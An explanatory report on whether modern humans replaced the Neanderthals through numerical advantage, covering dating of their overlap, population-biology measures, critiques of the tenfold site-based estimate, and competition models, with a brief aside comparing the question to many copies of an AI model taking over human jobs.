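# Numerical advantage and competitive exclusion in the replacement of the Neanderthals

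## What happened to the Neanderthals, and what would it mean for numbers to decide it?

Neanderthals were a human population that lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Their range extended from the Iberian Peninsula to the Altai Mountains of southern Siberia. They hunted large animals, used fire, made stone tools and, as far as bones and DNA show, lived in small groups. Modern humans, *Homo sapiens*, evolved in Africa. The two lineages split roughly 520,000 to 630,000 years ago, according to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026). Modern humans spread through Neanderthal territory during the Neanderthals' last few thousand years, and afterwards were the only people there.

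The replacement was the end of the Neanderthals as a separate population and the occupation of their range by modern humans, whatever the cause. Researchers have proposed a harsher climate, disease, inbreeding, and better tools or greater intelligence among modern humans. Other explanations are numerical. In these, modern humans were more numerous or had slightly more surviving children, and they displaced the Neanderthals through competition for the same land. These explanations do not require individual Neanderthals to have been less capable than individual modern humans, but they do require enough time for competition to have this effect, so this report covers the dates first.

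### Arrival, disappearance and overlap

Some of the oldest directly dated modern human bones in Europe come from the Ilsenhöhle, a cave at Ranis in central Germany. Mylopotamitaki, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000 years ago*, identified 13 pieces of human bone there and recovered mitochondrial DNA from 11 of them, all modern human. The two layers that held these people's stone tools date to between about 47,500 and 43,300 years ago, and the sparse finds suggest that small groups made short visits. A child's tooth from Grotte Mandrin in southeastern France suggests that modern humans were in Europe much earlier, about 54,000 years ago, but Mylopotamitaki and colleagues note that the tooth has not been directly dated or genetically identified.

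The date of the Neanderthals' disappearance is harder to fix, because it lies close to the limit of radiocarbon dating. The method measures how much of a radioactive form of carbon remains in a sample. After 50,000 years so little remains that contamination with one percent modern carbon makes a sample appear only 37,000 years old, as a member of a large dating project explained in The Conversation. A bone from Goyet in Belgium, for example, was radiocarbon dated to 37,000 to 36,000 years ago, well after the Neanderthals were expected to have disappeared. Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, attribute this date to varnish on the bone. They found that its mitochondrial DNA matches that of another Goyet bone dated to 43,000 to 42,000 years ago.

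So the youngest dates are the least reliable. But dates close to 40,000 years ago from some sites don't have these problems. *Multi-method dating reveals 200 ka of Middle Palaeolithic occupation* (2024), for example, dates Neanderthal use of the Maras rock shelter, in the Rhône Valley, to as late as about 39,280 years ago. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) still treats the date of their disappearance from Iberia as unsettled.

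Estimates of how long Neanderthals and modern humans shared Europe range from 2,600 to some 10,000 years. In 2014 a team under Thomas Higham of Oxford dated around 200 samples from 40 sites and estimated an overlap of 2,600 to 5,400 years, according to HeritageDaily's *Neanderthals ‘overlapped’ with modern humans for up to 5,400 years* (2014). The Ranis bones moved the start of the overlap back, and Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, give at least 5,000 years. The anthropology magazine SAPIENS reports an estimate of some 10,000 years, which depends on accepting the early French dates.

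These figures cover the whole continent, but Neanderthals in Spain had no dealings with modern humans in Germany. Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues (2023), in *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe*, split Europe into 16 regions and estimated when Neanderthal tool industries ended and modern human ones began in each. In four regions, the Neanderthal industries ended before the modern human ones began. In the lower Danube basin, the two overlapped for at least 4,800 years. This minimum is the gap between the near ends of the wide error ranges for the two dates; the best estimates are almost 8,000 years apart. The minimum fell to about 2,000 years when the team kept only dates from material with signs of human handling.

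Archaeologists who date people by their tools can also be wrong about who made the tools. Those from Ranis belong to a tradition that some specialists had attributed to Neanderthals until the bones showed otherwise. Elsewhere, estimates of the overlap are short. Leiden University (2022) reported one in France and northern Spain from about 42,000 to about 40,000 years ago, and *The Human Remains From the MIS 6 Site of Grotta Del Poggio* (2025) describes a brief overlap in southern Italy, around 44,000 to 43,000 years ago, with little or no contact. In Belgium the evidence conflicts. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, count the Neanderthals there as contemporaries of modern humans in northwestern Europe from about 47,000 years ago, but they also cite radiocarbon dates on bone tools that suggest the two never overlapped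 in Belgium itself.

A numerical explanation therefore has to fit within roughly 2,000 to 10,000 years across Europe, and far less in some regions. A process that needs 25,000 years is too slow under any of these estimates.

Neanderthals and modern humans interbred. Sümer and colleagues date the main episode to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago, and it left present-day people outside Africa with 2–3% Neanderthal ancestry. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues so far know of no recent modern human ancestor for any of 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago and have yielded nuclear DNA.

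### How to measure a population

Arguments about replacement use a handful of terms from population biology, some of which have misleading everyday meanings.

A *generation* is the average age of parents when their children are born. Tsoupas and colleagues set it at 25 years and Sümer and colleagues at 29. Five thousand years is therefore 200 generations by the first value and about 172 by the second. The examples below use 25 years.

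The *growth rate* is births minus deaths over a stated period, divided by the size of the population. If 100 people have four births and three deaths in a year, they grow by 1% per year. At that rate, they grow by 28% over a 25-year generation, so a growth rate means little unless the period is given.

No population grows like that for long. *Carrying capacity* is the number of people a territory can support with a given way of life. If the reindeer in a valley can feed 100 hunters through the leanest years, the valley's capacity for reindeer hunters is 100; people who also fish might number 150 on the same ground. The simplest way to join growth and capacity is the logistic formula:

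growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

Here r is the growth rate in empty land, N the number of people present and K the carrying capacity. With r at 30% per generation and K at 100, a population of 50 grows by 15% per generation, one of 100 stays the same size, and one of 110 shrinks by 3%. Carrying capacity applies to animals too. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues estimated how much game each European region could support, and found that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped for longer where the carrying capacity for small and medium-sized herbivores was higher.

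Biological *fitness* is the average number of offspring who survive to reproduce. Suppose 50 Neanderthal couples raise 100 children to adulthood while 50 modern human couples raise 105. The modern humans then have a relative fitness of 1.05, a 5% advantage per generation. Strength, intelligence, a sheltered valley or a run of mild winters may all contribute to fitness, and the ratio alone is not enough to identify the cause.

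The last pair of terms, census size and effective size, causes the most trouble in interpreting genetic evidence. *Census size* is the number of people alive. *Effective size* is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and equal chances of parenthood, that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate as the real one. Effective size is usually smaller than census size. For example, if a population of 100 includes 40 children, and only 10 men and 30 women become parents of the next generation, a standard formula gives an effective size of 4 × 10 × 30 / (10 + 30), or 30.

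An estimate of effective size also applies only to a particular period. Sümer and colleagues estimated that the population at Ranis had an effective size of around 300 over roughly its last 50 generations, based on long stretches of DNA in which the copies inherited from both parents match. They estimated about 160 over the last 15 generations, based on DNA segments shared between one member of the population and a woman buried in Czechia. Neither figure is a count of the modern humans in central Europe at the time.

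### Four claims, one valley

"Numbers decided it" can mean that modern humans arrived in greater numbers, that they had more surviving children, that the same land supported more of them, or that they had a larger population elsewhere from which migrants kept coming. People often treat these as the same claim, but one can be true when the others are false.

In a hypothetical valley with food for 100 people, 300 modern humans join 100 Neanderthals. The two groups live the same way, raise the same number of children per person and do not interbreed. If hunger reduces both groups at the same rate until the valley can feed everyone, 25 Neanderthals and 75 modern humans remain. The newcomers' larger numbers have given them a majority, but because the groups are equally fit, only chance will change their shares further.

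If only 10 modern humans arrive, but with a relative fitness of 1.05, they start out outnumbered ten to one. The ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals then rises by 5% per generation, so the two groups become equal in size after about 47 generations, or nearly 1,200 years. Until then, anyone counting heads would have called the Neanderthals the dominant population, even though their share of the combined population had been falling since the first generation.

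A difference in carrying capacity works less directly. Suppose again that 10 modern humans arrive, and that in an empty valley they would multiply at the same rate as Neanderthals, 30% per generation. But they fish as well as hunt, so the valley could hold 150 of them. With 110 people present, all drawing on the same food, the logistic formula gives a 3% decline per generation for the Neanderthals and 8% growth for the modern humans. The modern humans have more surviving children here, but only because the valley is crowded. The effect also depends on how much the two groups compete. If the modern humans ate only fish and left the reindeer to the Neanderthals, their higher capacity would not harm the Neanderthals.

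In the final case, modern humans have no local advantage. Their fitness and capacity are the same as the Neanderthals', and only 10 of them arrive each generation, but they come from a large population beyond the pass, while no Neanderthals arrive. Each time, the valley has 110 people and food for 100, so both groups lose one in eleven. The Neanderthals fall from 100 to 91, then to 83. After 25 generations there are nine of them, and after 50, or 1,250 years, fewer than one on average. If 10 Neanderthals had also arrived each generation from a reserve outside the valley, the population would have settled at half Neanderthals and half modern humans.

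Published models also include these choices, often in a list of settings. In the simulations of Tsoupas and colleagues, Neanderthals and the first modern humans in Europe have the same underlying growth rate, 0.8 per generation, but the maximum local population is two to ten times higher for modern humans. The simulations therefore include the third claim but not the second. The higher maximum is an assumption, and the genetic data barely narrowed its range.

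Each claim also needs different evidence. Many modern human sites from after the replacement would show that modern humans became numerous, but that is compatible with all four stories, including the one in which 10 people walked into a valley of 100. The earliest arrivals look more like those 10 people than like the crowd of 300. Mylopotamitaki and colleagues describe small pioneer groups at Ranis, and Sümer and colleagues found that the population there left no descendants among people alive today, so modern humans evidently did not always succeed in Europe.

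The four claims also differ in how they relate to ability. Warmer clothing or better planning could explain an extra surviving child or a higher carrying capacity. The crowd of 300 and the steady trickle over the pass require no difference in ability within the valley, but we would still need to explain why the country beyond the pass was so full.

People have extended the question to artificial intelligence because AI systems can be copied. A trained model is a set of files, and an operator with enough hardware can run many instances of it at once. Even if each copy is no better than a person at a given job, or somewhat worse, the copies together might still do most of the work and hold most of the positions that people now hold.

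## Did modern humans outnumber Neanderthals, and by how much?

The best-known estimate is that modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals by ten to one. Paul Mellars and Jennifer French, archaeologists at the University of Cambridge, published it in *Science* in July 2011, after comparing the sites that the two groups left in south-western France. The figure covers only that region and is the product of three smaller ratios. Other archaeologists have questioned the ratios, whether they should be multiplied, and who made the tools. Estimates of absolute numbers, from sites and from DNA, do not settle the question, and some suggest the opposite.

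### Counting people by their rubbish

Archaeologists cannot count Palaeolithic people directly because too few skeletons survive. Instead they count *proxies*, which are remains whose quantity should rise and fall with population. *The demography of the Upper Palaeolithic hunter–gatherers of Southwestern France* (French 2015) describes how the main proxies work. It draws on 542 sites and covers the modern humans who lived in the region after the Neanderthals, from about 39,500 to 11,500 years ago.

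The simplest proxy for population size is the number of sites. French counted any place with at least one stone artefact characteristic of a period, then divided the total by the length of the period, because a tradition that lasted 5,000 years had longer to leave traces than one that lasted 1,000. But the same number of people leave more sites if they move camp more often. Ten sites from the same thousand years may have been left by ten groups living side by side, or by one group that moved once a century. Erosion also destroys old open-air sites. French corrected for this, but no similar correction exists for caves and rock shelters, which made up about two-thirds of her sample and are easier to find.

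Site area should reflect the size of the group that camped there. A small site is fairly good evidence of a small group, but a large one could hold the rubbish of either a large group or a few people who returned many times. Excavators rarely dig a whole site, so many recorded areas are minimums. French could find a size for only 238 of her 542 sites.

Archaeologists also measure the density of rubbish within a site. French counted retouched tools (stone tools with trimmed or resharpened edges) per square metre per thousand years. She left out waste flakes because early excavators often didn't keep them. But the number of tools depends on access to good flint as well as on the number of people. Toolmakers who fetch flint from far away resharpen a piece and keep it, while those who live beside a source can throw it away and easily replace it.

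To estimate the meat at a site, French multiplied the smallest number of animals that could account for the bones by the amount of meat on each animal. This estimate can be wrong if people burned bones as fuel, stored meat, or left the heavy parts of a carcass at the kill site. She considers it the least reliable of her measures and prefers counts of sheltered sites and of retouched tools.

The number of radiocarbon dates from each period offers another rough check on population, because more people should leave more charcoal and bone to date. But the number also depends on research budgets. In *Upper Palaeolithic population histories of Southwestern France* (2015), French and Collins compared dates with site counts and found broadly the same ups and downs, including a marked decline around 28,000 years ago and a recovery around 25,000 years ago. The evidence behind the two measures decays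 in different ways, so their agreement is some reason to trust both. Where they disagreed, though, the dates peaked while the site counts dipped. The comparison starts only about 40,000 years ago, so it includes no Neanderthal population to compare with modern humans. Extending it further back would include the period when radiocarbon dating is weakest.

### Three ratios and their product

Mellars and French used a database of sites that Pierre-Yves Demars of the University of Bordeaux had compiled for an area of 75,000 square kilometres. They compared three periods, each with its own toolmaking tradition. The dates and site counts below come from the news report *Modern Humans 10, Neandertals 1* (2011), and the last column is calculated by division.

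| Tradition | Years ago | Makers, according to Mellars and French | Sites | Sites per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Mousterian | 55,000–44,000 | Neanderthals | 26 | 2.4 |
| Châtelperronian | 44,000–40,250 | Neanderthals | 37 | 9.9 |
| Aurignacian | 40,250–35,000 | Modern humans | 147 | 28.0 |

The tenfold figure concerns the step from the Châtelperronian to the Aurignacian. These numbers put the increase in sites at 2.8 times, while *Did Homo sapiens outnumber Neanderthals* (2011), a blog post on the study, puts it at about 2.5 after the adjustment for time. Modern human sites were also twice as large on average, although the two ranges of size overlapped, and each square metre held nearly twice as many tools and animal bones. If we take "nearly twice" as 1.8, the calculation is:

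2.5 × 2 × 1.8 = 9

With 2.8 for the sites, the product is 10.1. This matches the published result of nine or ten.

Multiplying the ratios of site number, site area and tool density gives the ratio of the total number of tools that two populations left. Suppose one population leaves 10 sites of 100 square metres, with 5 tools per square metre, and another leaves 25 sites of 200 square metres, with 9 tools per square metre. The first has left 5,000 tools and the second 45,000, or 9 times as many (2.5 × 2 × 1.8). If people in both populations discard the same number of tools per year, this is also the ratio of people. Multiplying also solves part of the mobility problem. A group that moves twice as often leaves twice as many sites with half as many tools in each, so the total stays the same, provided that archaeologists find and recognise the sparser sites.

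Erik Trinkaus, a palaeoanthropologist at Washington University in St. Louis, doubted that site counts reflect population size. He told the Associated Press that highly mobile hunter-gatherers leave far fewer recognisable sites than people whose rubbish piles up in one place for much of the year. If Neanderthals moved more than modern humans, site counts would miss some of them.

Multiplying the number of sites by their average area and average tool density can also give the wrong total. If one site covers 300 square metres with 1 tool per square metre and another covers 100 square metres with 9, they hold 1,200 tools together, but the multiplication gives 2 × 200 × 5, or 2,000. The result is too high because the larger site has the lower density. This error would distort the ratio between two populations if the relationship between site area and tool density differed between them.

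### How firm is the ten?

According to *Modern Humans 10, Neandertals 1*, Mellars and French argued that the three proxies can be multiplied because they are independent measures of population. But independent measures of the same thing should be averaged. Multiplication is right only if each proxy captures a different component of the total, such as the number of camps, the people per camp and the time they spent there. The more the proxies overlap, the smaller the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals becomes.

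| Assumption | Modern humans per Neanderthal |
|---|---|
| All three ratios are separate components | 9.0 |
| Leave out tool and bone density | 5.0 |
| Leave out site area | 4.5 |
| Leave out the number of sites | 3.6 |
| Site area and density both measure group size, so average those two | 4.7 |
| All three measure the same thing, so average them | 2.1 |
| All three are separate, but each is a quarter too high | 4.6 |

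The averages are geometric means, the usual choice for ratios. In the last row, three 25% errors in the same direction compound, reducing nine to less than five.

Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel, a specialist in prehistoric populations at the French research agency CNRS, accepted the multiplication. He said that even adding the factors together would mean modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals by more than five to one. The figures above add up to 6.3, but the sum isn't a sensible lower limit, because two identical populations would have three ratios of 1, which add up to three to one.

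Each ratio also has its own problems. James O'Connell, an anthropologist at the University of Utah, pointed out that some Australian hunter-gatherers occupy site areas about ten times as large as those of the San people of the Kalahari, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the number of people. Because site area can vary this much between cultures, a doubling of the average at the transition is weak evidence of larger groups.

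*Demography and the demise of Neandertals* (Dogandžić and McPherron, 2013), a formal comment published two years after the original paper, challenged, among other things, the assumption that a site was open and available for people to use throughout its period. For example, suppose a Châtelperronian layer and an Aurignacian layer each hold 10 tools per square metre. Dividing by the full length of each period gives rates of 2.7 and 1.9 tools per square metre per thousand years. But if the Châtelperronian layer built up in 500 years and the Aurignacian one in 5,000, the true rates while people were using the sites were 20 and 2. Mellars and French replied the same year. In her 2015 study, French still divided by the length of the whole period, or of the sub-period where she could identify one, and referred readers to the critique.

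The length of the periods affects the site counts too. If the Châtelperronian lasted 2,000 years instead of 3,750, its 37 sites amount to 18.5 per thousand years, and the increase in sites falls from 2.8 times to 1.5. The combined estimate then drops from tenfold to a little over fivefold. In Live Science's *Masses of Humans May Have Sent Neanderthals Packing*, Francesco d'Errico of the University of Bordeaux said that every parameter in the study, including the chronology, was open to question, and that equally acceptable choices might have given a much smaller contrast.

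French's later work gives the most useful test because she applied the same three proxies to five successive traditions of modern humans, and this time the proxies conflicted. Within the Aurignacian and the Gravettian, the tradition that followed it, tool density at sheltered sites was lowest in the Early Aurignacian (a median of 6.8 tools per square metre per thousand years) and highest in the Middle Gravettian (17.7). Meat weight was lowest in the Middle Gravettian, when tool density peaked, and highest in the Early Gravettian before it. None of the differences in tool density or meat weight between periods was statistically significant, which is unsurprising because she had usable meat figures for only 24 sites.

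French asked in a footnote what this meant for the tenfold figure. The figure may be an overestimate, or the increase may be more convincing because all three proxies agree at the arrival of modern humans, when they so often disagree afterwards. The second reading has some force, but not much, because if each proxy had been as likely to fall as to rise, all three would have risen together one time in eight.

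French's site counts also vary widely with no change of species. Among modern humans, they rise from 6 sites per thousand years in the Late Gravettian to 91 in the Late Solutrean a few thousand years later, a fifteenfold difference. She notes that some of this difference comes from dividing by very short periods. Still, an increase of 2.5 or 2.8 times is well within the range for modern humans alone.

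### Whose tools, and from which centuries?

The ratio depends on Neanderthals having made the Châtelperronian, which is less secure than it was in 2011. Gravina, Bachellerie and colleagues (2018), in *No Reliable Evidence for a Neanderthal-Châtelperronian Association at La Roche-à-Pierrot, Saint-Césaire*, note that the attribution rests on Neanderthal remains from only two sites, and they reject the association at one of them. *Stone tools in shifting sands*, a review of research on the tradition, describes the debate over its makers as ever-present. Some attributions to modern humans are also disputed. Zilhao, d’Errico and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Driven Paradigm Shift for the Middle-to-Upper Palaeolithic Transition*, say that the human remains others have used to link two early traditions with modern humans are not diagnostic in shape. One of the two is the Ranis tradition, although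 the DNA from Ranis is modern human.

Leaving out the Châtelperronian doesn't fix the calculation. Comparing the Late Mousterian directly with the Aurignacian gives a nearly 12-fold increase in site numbers alone. The Châtelperronian has about four times as many sites per thousand years as the Mousterian before it. If site counts follow population, and if Neanderthals made both sets of tools, their numbers quadrupled shortly before they disappeared. If modern humans made some of the Châtelperronian tools, part of the modern human increase came before the period that Mellars and French assigned to it. The count may also reflect something other than population, such as how easily archaeologists recognise each tradition from a few pieces of stone.

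Timing is a further difficulty, because nearly all of the study's Aurignacian period, from 40,250 to 35,000 years ago, falls after the Neanderthals had gone. The tenfold figure therefore compares Neanderthals before the replacement with modern humans after it, rather than two populations living in the Dordogne at the same time. An average over 5,250 years also can't show how many modern humans first arrived, though the University of Cambridge, in announcing the result, described the earliest ones as entering the region in at least ten times the numbers of the Neanderthals already there. A group that began at a tenth of the Neanderthals' number could have grown to ten times the Neanderthals' number within the period by increasing 2.2% per generation, and would have left much the same average if it grew faster and then levelled off.

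French's figures for the Aurignacian give Mellars some support. She found about 30 sites per thousand years in its early phase and 31 in its late phase, so there is no sign of a slow build-up over the whole period. But the early phase lasted 3,500 years, or 140 generations, so the population could have started small and grown within that phase without the average showing it.

Morin's *Evidence for declines in human population densities during the early Upper Paleolithic* (2008) uses animal remains to argue that western Europe became less densely populated around the time of the transition. A fall in density and a tenfold rise cannot both have happened in the same place at the same time, but they could belong to different centuries, since the early Upper Palaeolithic covers several thousand years and includes the Châtelperronian. Periods as long as those in the Mellars and French study would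 average out a decline lasting a few hundred years.

João Zilhão of the University of Barcelona called the method outdated and also objected to the conclusion. He told the Associated Press that the genetic and fossil evidence showed that modern humans had assimilated the Neanderthals. But assimilation doesn't rule out a difference in numbers. A small population that interbreeds with a much larger one can disappear into it within a few generations, and a review abstract quoted in Discover's *Neandertal-"modern" mixing* presents the rapid absorption of the Neanderthals as consistent with an imbalance in size between the two gene pools.

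Several critics accepted that modern humans were more numerous. Trinkaus objected that archaeologists had long ago rejected estimates based on remains pooled over thousands of years, but two years earlier he had argued that early modern humans probably lived at higher densities than Neanderthals, because they used more resources and worked more intensively. Christopher Ramsey of the University of Oxford saw the study as quantitative support for what many of his colleagues already believed. Even Mellars did not treat numbers as an alternative to ability, because he thought that better technology and behaviour had allowed modern humans to become so numerous.

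### Headcounts

An estimate of Europe's population would allow a different check. Bocquet-Appel and colleagues produced one in 2005 from the distribution of archaeological sites. *Did Homo sapiens outnumber Neanderthals* reports their estimate as an average of 4,424 people during the Aurignacian, with a 16-fold range from 1,738 to 28,359.

Schmidt and Zimmermann's *Population dynamics and socio-spatial organization of the Aurignacian* (2019) gives a lower estimate of 1,500 people (range 900 to 3,800) for 1.5 million square kilometres of western and central Europe, or about one person per 1,000 square kilometres. The study identifies 13 core areas where sites cluster, which contain 81% of the sites it used. South-western France had the most people, about 440, followed by northern Spain with 260 and Belgium with 210.

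These estimates rely on the Cologne Protocol. Researchers map the areas where sites cluster, use the distances over which people carried stone to work out how many groups each area could have held, and multiply by the size of groups among recent hunter-gatherers. The result therefore depends on whether Ice Age groups resembled recent ones, and also on the date. *Large scale and regional demographic responses to climatic changes in Europe*, which applies the same protocol to the end of the Ice Age, finds that a cold period beginning 12,700 years ago cut the total population by half. Modern humans had no rival in Europe by then, so climate alone could change the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals by a factor of two.

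The magazine Archaeology puts the Neanderthal population at 10,000 to 70,000 when modern humans arrived. The upper figure comes from demographic modelling and covers Asia as well as Europe.

| Population | Area and period | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans | Europe, Aurignacian | Distribution of sites (Bocquet-Appel and colleagues) | 4,424 people (1,738–28,359) |
| Modern humans | Western and central Europe, Aurignacian | Clusters of sites (Schmidt and Zimmermann) | 1,500 people (900–3,800) |
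| Modern humans | South-western France, Aurignacian | Clusters of sites (Schmidt and Zimmermann) | 440 people |
| Neanderthals | Europe and Asia, when modern humans arrived | Range reported by Archaeology; upper limit from demographic modelling | 10,000–70,000 people |
| Neanderthals | Europe, long-term | Genetic diversity (Neanderthal Genome Project) | 1,500–3,500 breeding women (effective size) |
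| Modern humans at Ranis | Central Europe, about 45,000 years ago | Matching stretches of DNA (Sümer and colleagues) | About 300 (effective size) |

These figures don't fit together. If modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals by nine to one across Europe, and there were 4,424 modern humans, then there were only 491 Neanderthals on the continent. *Did Homo sapiens outnumber Neanderthals* makes this calculation and finds the result incredible. Even the highest estimate for modern humans, 28,359, gives only 3,151 Neanderthals. Schmidt and Zimmermann's central figure implies 167 Neanderthals in all of western and central Europe, and their figure for south-western France implies 49 in that region. Neanderthals had already lasted for several hundred thousand years, and a later section deals with how long such small populations can last.

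The archaeological estimates may be too low. The same blog post compares them with the Aleut, hunter-gatherers of the Alaskan islands, who numbered about 25,000 on some 30,000 square kilometres of land at contact with modern Europeans. That is roughly 800 times the average density that Schmidt and Zimmermann estimate for the Aurignacian. But the Aleut lived off the sea, and most of Ice Age Europe was far from a coast. The comparison shows that hunter-gatherers can live very densely where food is rich, but not how densely people lived on the inland plains where reindeer and horse were the main game.

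### What DNA can and cannot count

Genetic estimates avoid the problem of missing sites, because a single well-preserved bone carries information about thousands of ancestors. But they give an effective population size, and no fixed factor converts that into the actual number of people. More than eight billion people are alive today, yet their genetic diversity corresponds to an effective size on the order of 10,000.

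One reason for the gap is that small generations count for more than large ones. The effective size over a long period is approximately the harmonic mean of the sizes in each generation. Suppose a population has 10,000 breeding members for nine generations and 500 for one:

10 / (9/10,000 + 1/500) ≈ 3,450

The ordinary average population is 9,050, but one small generation cuts the effective size to little more than a third of that. A geneticist would not see from the DNA that the population was 10,000 for most of that time.

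Isolation between groups matters at least as much. Imagine 5,000 breeding adults living in 100 groups of 50 who almost always find partners within their own group. Everyone carries two copies of each gene, so two copies taken from the same group have a 1 in 100 chance of descending from a single copy in the previous generation. If all 5,000 people mixed freely, the chance would be 1 in 10,000. One individual's recent ancestry therefore suggests a population of about 50, when the real population is 100 times as large. Over much longer periods the effect can reverse, because isolated groups preserve different variants, and their combined diversity may suggest more people than were ever alive at once.

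Geneticists have disagreed about the size of the Neanderthal population. In 2017 Alan Rogers and colleagues argued that Neanderthals had formed a large population, deeply divided into separate groups. Mafessoni and Prüfer (2017), in *Better support for a small effective population size of Neandertals*, replied that the evidence favoured a small effective size. Even if the effective size was small, the number of living Neanderthals could have been much larger, for the reasons above.

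Comparing two effective sizes is just as unreliable as comparing an effective size with a census. The same blog post cites a Neanderthal Genome Project estimate of 1,500 to 3,500 breeding women, which doubles to 3,000 to 7,000 when men are included. Dividing that by the figure of about 300 for Ranis would suggest that Neanderthals outnumbered modern humans by at least ten to one. But this ratio is meaningless, because the Neanderthal figure reflects diversity built up over a very long time, while the Ranis figure covers only the recent past of one small group.

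The amount of Neanderthal DNA in living people doesn't reveal the ratio either. *Numerical supremacy of modern humans* (2011) illustrates this with a calculation. If modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals by ten to one, and the mixed population ended up with 4% Neanderthal ancestry, modern humans must have absorbed close to half of the Neanderthals. With the 2–3% found today outside Africa, the share falls to between a fifth and a third. If the two populations were the same size, the same 2–3% would require modern humans to absorb only 2 or 3 Neanderthals in every 100. The ancestry alone therefore fits either ratio, and choosing between them would require knowing how often the groups interbred. The calculation also assumes that all Neanderthal ancestry was equally likely to survive in later generations.

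### Is there a ratio for Europe?

No one can state a reliable ratio for Europe as a whole. Comparing the range for modern humans from Bocquet-Appel and colleagues with the 10,000 to 70,000 Neanderthals reported in Archaeology gives anything from nearly three modern humans per Neanderthal to 40 Neanderthals per modern human. Much of this spread comes from comparing estimates made with different methods, and the Neanderthal figure also includes Asia. A reliable ratio would require estimates of both populations made in the same way, for the same area and the same centuries, and none of these estimates meets those conditions.

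Extending the French result to the rest of the continent is just as doubtful. In World Archaeology's *The demise of Neanderthals*, the continental argument depends on the region being typical, and there is reason to think it wasn't. Mellars and French chose the region because it has the largest concentration of Neanderthal and early modern human sites in Europe. Schmidt and Zimmermann estimate that it held nearly 30% of the Aurignacian people in western and central Europe. Ludovic Slimak, an archaeologist at the University of Toulouse, told Live Science that a population explosion there would not prove that modern humans' numbers ended the Neanderthals elsewhere, even in other parts of France.

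A population increase in south-western France is more likely than not, since all three proxies rose and scholars who disliked the method had reached a similar view by other means. The data fit an increase by a factor of between two and ten, depending on how much the proxies overlap, and the lower half of that range needs fewer assumptions. This range applies to the region after modern humans had settled it. There is no usable ratio for the centuries of contact, and the earliest sites suggest only small, scattered groups. An explanation based on numbers therefore has to work even if the newcomers started as a minority.

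## When does competition leave only one population?

A few newcomers can replace a large resident population only if their numbers keep growing on land that is already full. The *competitive exclusion principle* is ecologists' general rule for when one competitor eliminates another. A pair of equations from the 1920s and 1930s makes the rule more precise and gives conditions under which both competitors survive.

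### The competitive exclusion principle

Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, put the rule in four words: "Complete competitors cannot coexist." Garrett Hardin, a biologist at the University of California, admitted that all four words were ambiguous, so he also spelled out the conditions:

- The two populations do not interbreed.
- They have the same ecological *niche*, which means roughly that they live on the same resources in the same way.
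- They occupy the same territory.
- One multiplies faster than the other, by however little.

The population that multiplies faster will then eventually displace the other completely. Hardin thought one would always multiply faster, because no two growth rates in the real world are exactly equal.

Hardin compared competitive exclusion to a savings bank with two customers. The bank pays one 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, it confiscates half of each customer's money. Eventually the customer with the higher rate has all the money. Hardin put no limit on how long this takes, though. If the bank pays interest yearly and the customers start with equal savings, the one with the lower rate still has 1% of the money after about 47,000 years. With an advantage that small, replacing the Neanderthals would have taken far longer than it did.

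Neanderthals and modern humans also fail the first condition, because they interbred. *Modeling the Disappearance of the Neanderthals Using Concepts of Population Dynamics* (Roberts and Bricher, 2018) applies the principle anyway and requires only that interbreeding was rare. This seems reasonable if the question is why the Neanderthals disappeared as a separate population, since competition could end that population even if some of its genes survived in modern humans.

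A more serious difficulty, as Hardin conceded, is that nobody can test the principle on its own. If one of two similar species dies out, the principle seems correct, but if both survive, a believer can decide they must differ in some way no one has noticed. The ornithologist David Lack, for example, once thought that the different beaks of Galápagos ground finches had little to do with diet. He changed his mind because he had come to accept the principle. Three species of ground finch lived in the same habitat on the same islands, so he reasoned that something must keep them from competing.

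Simha et al. (2022) note that, under the principle, ecologists must find a difference of this kind behind every case of coexistence. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), published in *Science* four months after Hardin's article, warned that such a "trite maxim" could lead researchers to neglect important evidence. Hardin defended the principle by arguing that Newton's first law has the same problem. No object in the universe is free of outside forces, so physicists can test the law only as part of a larger theory.

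Evidence that Neanderthals shared a niche with modern humans therefore has to come from where the two groups lived and what they ate, not from the Neanderthals' disappearance.

### The Lotka-Volterra equations

Vito Volterra in 1926 and Alfred Lotka in 1932 described competition mathematically. Their equations extend the logistic formula by counting rivals as part of the crowd:

Neanderthal growth rate = r_N × (1 − (N + a × M) / K_N)

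modern human growth rate = r_M × (1 − (M + b × N) / K_M)

N and M are the numbers of Neanderthals and modern humans. K_N and K_M are their carrying capacities when the other group is absent, and r_N and r_M are their growth rates in empty land.

The new terms are the *competition coefficients*, a and b. a measures how much one modern human reduces Neanderthal growth, compared with one additional Neanderthal. If a is 1, the two have the same effect. If a is 0.5, it takes two modern humans to reduce Neanderthal growth as much as one more Neanderthal would, perhaps because they get half their food elsewhere. If a is above 1, each modern human reduces Neanderthal growth more than another Neanderthal would. Modern humans might have had this effect by driving Neanderthals off good hunting grounds or infecting them with new diseases, since eating the same food in the same amounts would not raise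 a above 1. Similarly, b measures how much one Neanderthal reduces modern human growth, compared with one additional modern human.

To find out who wins, imagine a few modern humans entering a valley that is full of Neanderthals. N is then equal to K_N, and M is close to zero, so the growth rate of the modern humans is:

r_M × (1 − b × K_N / K_M)

A few modern humans in a valley full of Neanderthals can increase if K_M is greater than b × K_N. Similarly, a few Neanderthals in a valley full of modern humans can increase if K_N is greater than a × K_M. Each condition can be true or false, so there are four possible outcomes.

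| Can modern humans grow when rare? | Can Neanderthals grow when rare? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Modern humans replace Neanderthals |
| No | Yes | Neanderthals keep the valley |
| Yes | Yes | Both persist |
| No | No | Starting numbers decide |

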